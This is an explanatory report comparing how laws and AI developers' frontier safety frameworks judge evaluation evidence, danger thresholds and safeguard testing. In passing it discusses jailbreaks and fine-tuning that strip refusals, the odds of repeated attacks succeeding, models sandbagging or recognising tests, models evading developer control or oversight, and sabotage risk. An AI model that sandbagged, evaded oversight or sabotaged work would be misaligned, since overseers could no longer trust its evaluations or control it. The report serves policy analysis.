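Companies have to test their safeguards under attack, for instance against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and fine-tuning (further training, which an attacker can use to remove the model's refusals). They must consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have managed to get around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The last requirement is unusual because it concerns the future, but it is sensible because attackers share methods, and a filter that works now may fail within a few months.

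Such tests provide part of the evidence needed to show that attacks become less likely or less deadly, but they can't show this alone, because it also depends on whether attackers can switch to another model. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would succeed about ten times on average. The Code doesn't set a number of attempts or a maximum success rate.

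Appendix 3.3 requires a "breadth and depth" of safeguard testing that matches how much the verdict of acceptable risk depends on specific safeguards. If a company accepts that its model could help a novice build a weapon and relies on a filter to prevent this, it has to test the filter thoroughly. If it has concluded that the model lacks the capability, it can test the filter lightly or not at all. This uses testing effort efficiently when the capability test is accurate, but if that test misses a dangerous model, the company will also have little reason to find out whether the model's safeguards would hold.

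## What do California's SB 53 and other US rules require developers to show?

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. They don't have to show that the tests are good or that a model is safe enough to release. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same requirements, though a new state office will be able to add to them. At the federal level, six companies made a voluntary promise to the White House in September 2026 to bring in outside auditors, but the promise doesn't specify how far the auditors should question the tests themselves.

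### A risk defined in deaths and dollars

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, gives the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

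- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These numbers measure only severity. The Act doesn't specify how probable a disaster must be for the risk to count as "material", so developers can disagree about what that word means as widely as they can about "unlikely" in the EU Code.

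The definition contains a baseline similar to those companies use to measure uplift. It excludes risk from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer could therefore dismiss a risk because a textbook contains the same information, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a model that works out why a novice's experiment keeps failing, since few textbooks offer that kind of help.

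The Act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties about evidence apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. Half of them bear directly on evaluations.

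| Topic | What the developer must describe | What the Act leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie, which tests to use, and how often a test may be wrong |
| Mitigations | How it applies them based on the results | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
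| Release and extensive internal use | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when it decides | What counts as adequate, and whether a bad result stops the release |
| Third parties | How it uses them to assess the risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Who they are, how independent they are, and how much access they get |
| Internal use | How it assesses and manages the risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight | How to test for this |

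The middle column reaches the decision level only in that a developer has to describe a process in which test results lead to safeguards and inform the choice to release. The remaining topics are standards, updates to the framework, the security of model weights, incident response and internal governance. Standards could become important because the developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If one of those set a maximum error rate for a bioweapons test, a developer would have to explain how it was addressing that limit.

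The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that companies commonly publish alongside a model.

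Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a company must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments for the models it uses internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders probably won't see them.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to prove

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it gives each new model 300 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and treats a score above 80% as crossing its threshold. Nobody has checked whether the quiz separates models that can help a novice from models that can't. The developer also describes its approach to the other topics. Its new model scores 62%. The developer releases the model, publishes the score and states that no outside evaluators took part in the assessment.

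This developer has probably complied with SB 53 as written. The Act contains nothing like the EU Code's rules on validity and elicitation. The developer has evidence at the technical level at best, and may not have even that if it ran the quiz only once.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to conclude that a model's risks are acceptable, so a developer that honestly describes poor evidence has done what the law requires. If the law instead required developers to prove that the risks were acceptable, a developer whose evidence was too poor to do so would have to hold the model back. The EU Code of Practice goes part of the way toward such a requirement by making signatories justify a conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

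SB 53 attaches no consequence to a low capability score, so the law itself doesn't treat one as proof of safety, but readers of the reports still could. The statute defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses, while the thresholds concern capabilities that "could pose" such a risk. No clause requires evidence for the steps from capability to harm. If the developer in the example reports that its "catastrophic risk assessment" found no threshold crossed, this may sound like a finding about mass casualties, even though the developer has only a quiz score.

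In the Act's findings, California's lawmakers say they intend to create more transparency. They do not claim that publication is enough, and add that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". There is a good case for starting with disclosure while the tests are immature, because it lets outside researchers notice when a developer relies on a quiz that nobody has validated. However, disclosure only helps if developers publish enough detail for others to criticise. The Act requires summaries, and it lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

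A developer can also change its framework. If its next model scored 82%, the developer could raise the threshold to 90%, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act sets no standard for the justification.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 comes closest to setting a standard of evidence in its ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so the exemption doesn't protect an honest claim that the developer had no reasonable basis for making.

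How much evidence a developer needs therefore depends on how much it claims. It needs an accurate record of the test to publish "the model scored 62%", but to publish "the model cannot help a novice build a weapon", it also needs some reasonable basis for thinking that the test would have detected a model that could. If the developer knew that better elicitation had raised the score to 85% and published only the 62%, the state could argue that the report was misleading. A cautious legal department is safest reporting scores and saying little about what they mean, which is unfortunate because the public most needs that explanation.

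Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, even though the ban on false statements applies to them.

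The state can enforce a company's policy because developers are liable for breaking their own frameworks. This also gives them a reason to promise less, since a developer that commits to an uplift trial for every model breaks the law if it skips one, while a developer that committed only to a quiz can legally skip the trial.

Unlike the European Commission, no California agency has the power under SB 53 to test a model, so the state would often struggle to discover a violation itself. The law relies more on insiders to report violations. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks who report a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Such an employee could report, for example, that a team ran an evaluation badly and then described it as rigorous.

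Like OpenAI, Anthropic has responded to the new laws with a separate document, a compliance framework for SB 53 that exists alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This could limit what the state can enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it could argue that the policy isn't its framework under the Act. The Attorney General might reply that the Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The ban on misleading statements should apply to both documents, since it covers anything a company states about managing catastrophic risk.

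### What New York adds

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same ten topics, and the same ban on misleading statements, with the same exception. Neither law sets a minimum level of evidence.

New York words the framework duty slightly more strictly than California. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. One sentence about using "industry-leading biology benchmarks" might therefore pass in California and fail in New York, though a detailed description of an unvalidated quiz should pass in both.

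The larger difference may turn out to be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps require developers to publish how they validated each test and how often past tests had missed a capability. It is less clear that the office could require tests to reach a given accuracy, because the additional requirements the Act mentions are all about reporting or publishing information. Senator Gounardes has introduced a bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, that would settle part of this question by instructing the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

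New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts as contents of the statement. The office can require more information, though the Act doesn't mention test results.

New York, like California, requires companies to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, but the New York office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

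### Would an auditor check adherence or truth?

Neither state requires an audit. An earlier draft of California's bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 to assess whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. Lawmakers removed this requirement before the bill passed. A separate New York State Senate bill would require a third party to report each year on whether a developer had complied with its framework, and on where the framework was too vague to tell.

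These are audits of adherence. In the running example, the auditor would confirm that the developer gave the model all 300 questions, scored the answers correctly and applied the 80% threshold. A developer could pass this audit every year with a quiz that cannot detect dangerous models. An audit of truth would examine whether the quiz can detect them, for instance by comparing its scores with the results of uplift studies.

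The White House accord is harder to classify. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers intend), including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and oversee the response.

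What the auditor has to check depends on who decides what the company intended. If the company intended to run a quiz before every release, the auditor only has to check that it did. If it intended to detect any model that can help a novice make a weapon, the auditor has to measure how often the quiz fails to detect one. The first audit is much cheaper, which gives the company a reason to prefer it, and the company hires the auditor. Yet the signatories expect the controls and audits to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". That is a conclusion about the models themselves, which an audit of adherence can't support.

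Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One of her examples is an evaluator that reviews controls it helped design. Without these definitions, two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound.

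In December, the companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditors will start up to a month before the standards they audit against are settled, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and wanted AI firms to police themselves.

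The federal government also has a framework for evaluating models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what evidence it calls for. The framework is voluntary, and the executive order behind it rules out treating it as a mandatory licence.

### Federal moves to displace state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that Congress has overridden state rules on the subject. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

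Members of Congress have since drafted broader measures. A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

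Besides changing who regulates, the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, so the government would have to decide what counts as unsafe and what evidence is enough. Nobody has to decide that under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The effect of weak tests would depend on who bears the burden of proof. A developer with weak tests could benefit from the lack of evidence if officials had to prove that its model was dangerous, but the same tests could keep the model off the market if the developer had to prove that it was safe.

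## How do developers conclude that a model is below a danger threshold?

Developers usually conclude that a model is below a danger threshold because it scores low on tests they chose themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a low score as sufficient. Anthropic once named tests in advance but now relies on arguments that can draw on any evidence. All three define their thresholds by what people could do with a model or by the harm that could follow, so they have to infer these from how the model performs in a test. None of them sets a limit on how often its tests may miss a dangerous model.

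### Which versions apply

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been at version 2 since April 15, 2025, but the company is revising it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the framework's two levels, "High" and "Critical", in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) grouped biological evaluations by the level of capability they assess.

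Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from April 17, 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026.

OpenAI has a second set of thresholds for its legal duties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four risks that the EU Code singles out, including harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in 2025, so a finding that a model is below every Preparedness threshold doesn't cover manipulation.

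### OpenAI: tests with preset alarms

A model has High capability under OpenAI's framework if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has Critical capability if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

For biological and chemical weapons, the High and Critical levels both describe what would happen in a laboratory. A model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training enough extra help "to create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment.

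OpenAI starts with scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for dangerous capabilities. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, its biological tests covered five stages of making a weapon, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They included questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures.

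The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, testing by experts or an assessment by an outside organisation. If no score crossed its indicative threshold, the group may find that the model is below both levels and "recommend no further action". OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

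The group doesn't have to reach that conclusion. OpenAI wants it to use "holistic judgment" and consider how robust the evaluations are. But the framework lets the group stop at the automated tests, so those tests need to be very good at detecting dangerous models.

OpenAI aims for evaluations that give "high precision and high recall" indications. Recall, or sensitivity, matters most when a low score clears a model. However, its framework doesn't define "high" or explain how OpenAI would measure recall. Measuring recall requires models known to have the capability, so that someone can count how many the test catches.

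Deep dives could help because a laboratory study with novices gives a result much closer to the truth than a quiz does. But if OpenAI did them only on models that raised an alarm, it would find the false alarms without learning which dangerous models the test had missed, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. In the invented example of 100 models, the test flagged 17, 8 of them correctly, and missed 2 dangerous ones. Perfect deep dives on the 17 flagged models would correctly show a precision of 47%. But because nobody had examined the other 83, the test would appear to have caught every dangerous model, a sensitivity of 100%, when its true sensitivity was 80%.

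The framework leaves room to avoid this problem. OpenAI's introduction to it mentions "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations", which could include models that passed. Deeper dives on those models can reveal dangers that the scalable evaluations missed, but they are also the easiest to skip when a release is close.

OpenAI's elicitation rules are fairly strong. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may later be able to do.

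This is sensible, but it makes it harder to conclude that a model is below a threshold. Suppose the indicative threshold is 70% and the model scores 55%. If 55% is a lower bound, the model's full ability could be 56% or 75%. OpenAI also needs to estimate how much the score could rise with better elicitation. It promises to take this uncertainty into account but doesn't give a margin. The framework is more explicit about sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to overcome it with better elicitation or to allow for it by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. Developers need an upper bound to rule out a capability even if the model isn't sandbagging.

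### From capability to severe harm

OpenAI considers the link between capability and harm when it chooses what to track. It fully tracks a capability only if the capability meets five criteria. One is that evaluations can measure capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". If this criterion is met, low scores are good evidence that the potential for harm is low.

But OpenAI applies this criterion to whole categories, such as biological and chemical capability, and its framework doesn't require a separate check for each test. A category could meet the criterion because a good laboratory study exists, even if the developer clears most models with a quiz. The relationship between a model's score and its usefulness to an attacker can also change over time. A model that correctly answers more questions about laboratory work will usually give better advice too, but if its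 training data included the questions, its score could rise without its advice improving. A new tool could also make the model more useful to an attacker without changing its score on a test that doesn't use the tool.

The criterion also affects which risks have a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a separate list of research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still plans to heighten safeguards if a model could meaningfully help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat. But finding that a model is below all of OpenAI's thresholds provides no information about its nuclear risk.

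A finding that a model is below a threshold can also cover later models. If OpenAI has found that a model is below its High threshold, models made by distilling it (training on its outputs), fine-tuning it or compressing it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This saves a lot of redundant testing, but if OpenAI misses a capability in the first model, it could also miss it in every model derived from it.

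*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, credits the company with thinking more clearly than before about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. It expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

### Proving that a model is above a threshold

OpenAI later made its first finding of Critical capability, in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

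OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

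This is much better evidence than a quiz score. In cybersecurity, testers can often observe the dangerous act itself in a controlled setting, so a working attack is close to a reference standard. But the threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert assessments that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. If OpenAI was wrong to generalise, the likely result is that Astra has safeguards it didn't need.

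A negative conclusion would have been harder to establish. One success shows that a model can break into a system, but repeated failures may only show that the testers used poor tools or didn't allow enough time. OpenAI's wording in August reflects this difference. The company took extra precautions when it couldn't rule out the capability, without waiting to prove that Astra had it.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability. The remaining negative conclusion is that neither model is Critical, meaning that neither can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, and neither can make a biological threat without human help. A quiz about standard laboratory problems would be weak evidence for this conclusion, because experts already know many of the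 answers and nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that has never existed.

### Google DeepMind: acceptable by definition

Google DeepMind's framework contains the clearest rule about models below a threshold. The framework sets two tiers of capability thresholds. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Tracked Capability Levels, added in version 3.1, are lower and cover "significant" risks. If a model has reached neither, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe risks.

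Developers argue that causing severe harm with a model requires certain capabilities, that their model lacks them, and that it therefore can't contribute much to severe harm. This reasoning is valid, so if both premises were certain, developers would need no other evidence. It also lets them use a test of the model's knowledge to support a claim about harm without estimating how many attackers there are.

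The first premise depends on how Google DeepMind sets the levels. It analyses the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause such harm. A path that nobody foresaw could require different capabilities. For example, analysts might assume that an attacker mainly needs laboratory advice, when the harder problem is coordinating several people who each know only part of the plan. A model that gives poor laboratory advice could still be good at coordinating them.

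The second premise depends on "early warning evaluations", which assess how close a model is to each level. Testers get tools and extra computing power where appropriate, as in OpenAI's tests, but the framework doesn't give an error rate. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put "significantly more effort" into eliciting capabilities than it does when assessing risk, and that its evaluations therefore have to be conservative. It also says its assessments will often be partly subjective.

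The lower tier of tracked levels makes the rule more cautious for weapons risks. A model just short of a critical level may still have reached a tracked level, and Google DeepMind must then assess the remaining risk before external deployment. Version 3.1 has no tracked levels for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, so a model just below the critical level in those areas counts as acceptable without that assessment.

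The framework also has an "alert threshold" for each critical level. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80% on a biology test and the alert threshold is 60%. A model that scores 65% triggers a closer analysis and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if Google DeepMind finds the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

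It is reasonable to adjust an alarm that has gone off too early, and Google DeepMind may also adjust its alarm if rapid progress suggests that the safety buffer is too small. But companies get much more feedback about false alarms than about missed capabilities. A false alarm delays a launch, so people quickly learn about it, while a missed capability may have no visible effect for years. A company that responds honestly to both kinds of feedback could therefore still end up with a threshold that is too high.

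Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except when the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. It does a full assessment again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The company can look for these changes with general benchmarks, but these benchmarks could miss an improvement at one biological task that doesn't raise their scores.

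Google DeepMind uses a safety case to support its assessment of the remaining risk when a model reaches a critical level. Its framework doesn't call for a safety case to show that a model is below that level. But that finding may be the only justification for releasing the model without extra safeguards, so it needs at least as much scrutiny. A safety case for it could set out the paths to harm, the capabilities each path requires, and the evidence that testers would have detected those capabilities.

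### Why a low score becomes less reassuring

The probability that a model is dangerous after a low score depends on how likely it was to be dangerous before the test. In a hypothetical example, a test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, the test clears 83, of which 2 (about 2%) are dangerous. If 50 out of 100 are dangerous, it clears 55, of which 10 (about 18%) are dangerous.

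The same test gives less assurance as a developer's models get closer to a danger threshold, so the developer needs a more sensitive test each year to stay as confident that they are below it. In practice, the test may well get worse, because models can learn the questions or recognise that they are being tested.

This is a problem for any rule that treats "no alarm" as having a fixed meaning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can correct for it by using judgment, and Google DeepMind can test more often when progress is fast. But neither framework requires the company to estimate how likely the capability is before testing and then update that estimate with the score. The initial estimate would also serve as the "before" record required for evidence at the belief level.

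### Anthropic: from preset tests to a strong argument

Anthropic has tried three approaches. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the closest to a rule that outsiders could check. It called for evaluations every three months and specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. It also used a sixfold "scaling buffer", intended to trigger warnings well before a model reached a dangerous level.

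In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed this policy. Its most recent round of evaluations had been three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. It had replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as also requiring an amendment. In one area, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because existing techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged that all these departures posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

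The missing buffer seems more important than the delay, because if testers can't tell how far a model is from a threshold, they also can't tell how long a low score will remain valid. The placeholder tasks show that a company with preset tests may also have to choose between following its policy and using the best evidence.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic could choose the tests, but it had to argue that the capability was absent, not just report that no test had triggered a warning. Weak evidence should therefore count against the developer. Anthropic also kept its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and repeated the commitment in May 2025.

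Showing that a model is below a danger threshold became harder as models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, so that it would not have to rely only on this finding. This is a good response to an uncertain negative result, because doing some of the safety work anyway reduces the harm if the result is wrong.

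Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected. The article attributes the ambiguity to earlier versions, which combined Anthropic's own commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. The difficulty of testing is probably a better explanation. In the current policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

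Version 3 therefore calls for analysis and a "strong argument" for safety. For sabotage by AI systems, the argument can initially be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations", but it has to include more as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This seems right. A developer can reasonably argue that a model is safe because it is weak, but that argument shouldn't be enough for a model that may be close to the threshold.

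Anthropic's second reason is that total risk depends on every developer, and if a careful one pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now presents the strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet them all regardless of what competitors do. At the novice weapons threshold, it expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it. In April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, which is weaker than a duty to pause.

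This second change matters more for safety than the first. A company could stop naming tests in advance and still promise not to proceed without a strong argument. Anthropic wanted flexible evidence because it had difficulty measuring capabilities, but only the collective-action reason explains why a failed argument should have fewer consequences. The strength of that reason depends on how competitors would respond to a pause.

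### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic no longer has to treat a poor test as decisive, which is an improvement. In its new Risk Reports, it must explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, not just whether a score crossed a threshold. It must also explain whether a model's benefits to society justify its risks, though this comparison doesn't cover the value of testing the model.

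GovAI considers these reports and Anthropic's new safety roadmap valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate countermeasures. GovAI thinks that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic implements it and how others react.

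The main drawback of relying on a "strong argument" rather than a preset threshold is that outsiders have less to hold Anthropic to. Researchers running a clinical trial usually state in advance which result would count as success, so that they can't choose a more flattering measure later. A preset threshold similarly constrains a developer under pressure to release a model. With a "strong argument", the developer can see all the results before deciding which ones matter. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, writing that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

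Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally through regulation with similar standards of evidence across countries. In the meantime, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external review of the Risk Reports since version 3.2, and the reviewers need its approval. This addresses the need for independent review, but the reviewers still have to decide what makes an argument strong.

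Anthropic could leave its choice of tests open and still publish, before testing, the results that would make it abandon its conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold. The EU Code already has a similar requirement that companies state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat it was concerned about more closely. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds, to design and deploy such a weapon. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The revised threshold describes the danger more precisely but doesn't make it easier to test for, since the obvious trial would require a real weapons programme.

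### xAI and Meta

xAI's framework of August 2025 stated its acceptance criteria as scores. To deploy a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

Limits on how often a model may answer harmful requests or lie are the easiest of the companies' rules to check. But they measure what a model is willing to do, so an extremely capable model could pass by refusing. A low answer rate may also give little protection against repeated attempts. If each rephrased request had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 20 times would get at least one answer about 56% of the time. A precise threshold also needs a justification, and it is hard to see why a model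 that lied in 49% of cases would be safe to deploy if one that lied in 51% would not.

Meta's framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes rather than capabilities. Meta worked out scenarios that could lead to each outcome, then considered how much a model would contribute. A model was at the highest level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, and at the next level down if it would provide significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario. Below that, Meta could release the model with appropriate safeguards. These thresholds were close to what people care about, but Meta couldn't observe the outcomes in a test. It had to judge from expert testing and uplift studies, so its conclusion required more assumptions than a conclusion about capability would.

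### The thresholds compared

The table gives the main threshold for each company, with biological and chemical weapons as the example where the companies define one.

| Company and version | Wording of the threshold | Evidence used | Conclusion permitted below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Automated tests of proxies with preset alarm scores, deep dives on request, and overall judgment | The model does not have High capability, and the safety group may recommend no further action |
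| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, critical levels | Capabilities at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Early warning evaluations, alert thresholds and expert analysis | If the model is also below every tracked level, its risk is acceptable for development and deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, known weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Tests not fixed in advance, with analysis in Risk Reports | The threshold's recommendation of a strong argument about misuse does not yet apply |
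| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and dishonesty in fewer than half of cases on MASK | The scores themselves | The model meets the criteria for deployment |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, or uniquely enabling someone to carry it out | Expert testing, uplift studies and judgment about threat scenarios | Meta may release the model with appropriate safeguards |

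## What must developers show about safeguards once a threshold is reached?

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must show that safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each prepare a written assessment of that risk. They can measure how often test attacks get past the safeguards, but they mostly have to judge who will attack and what would happen next. None of their policies sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk. All three policies also let the developer consider what other companies' models already make possible, which changes what it has to prove.

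### From diagnosis to treatment

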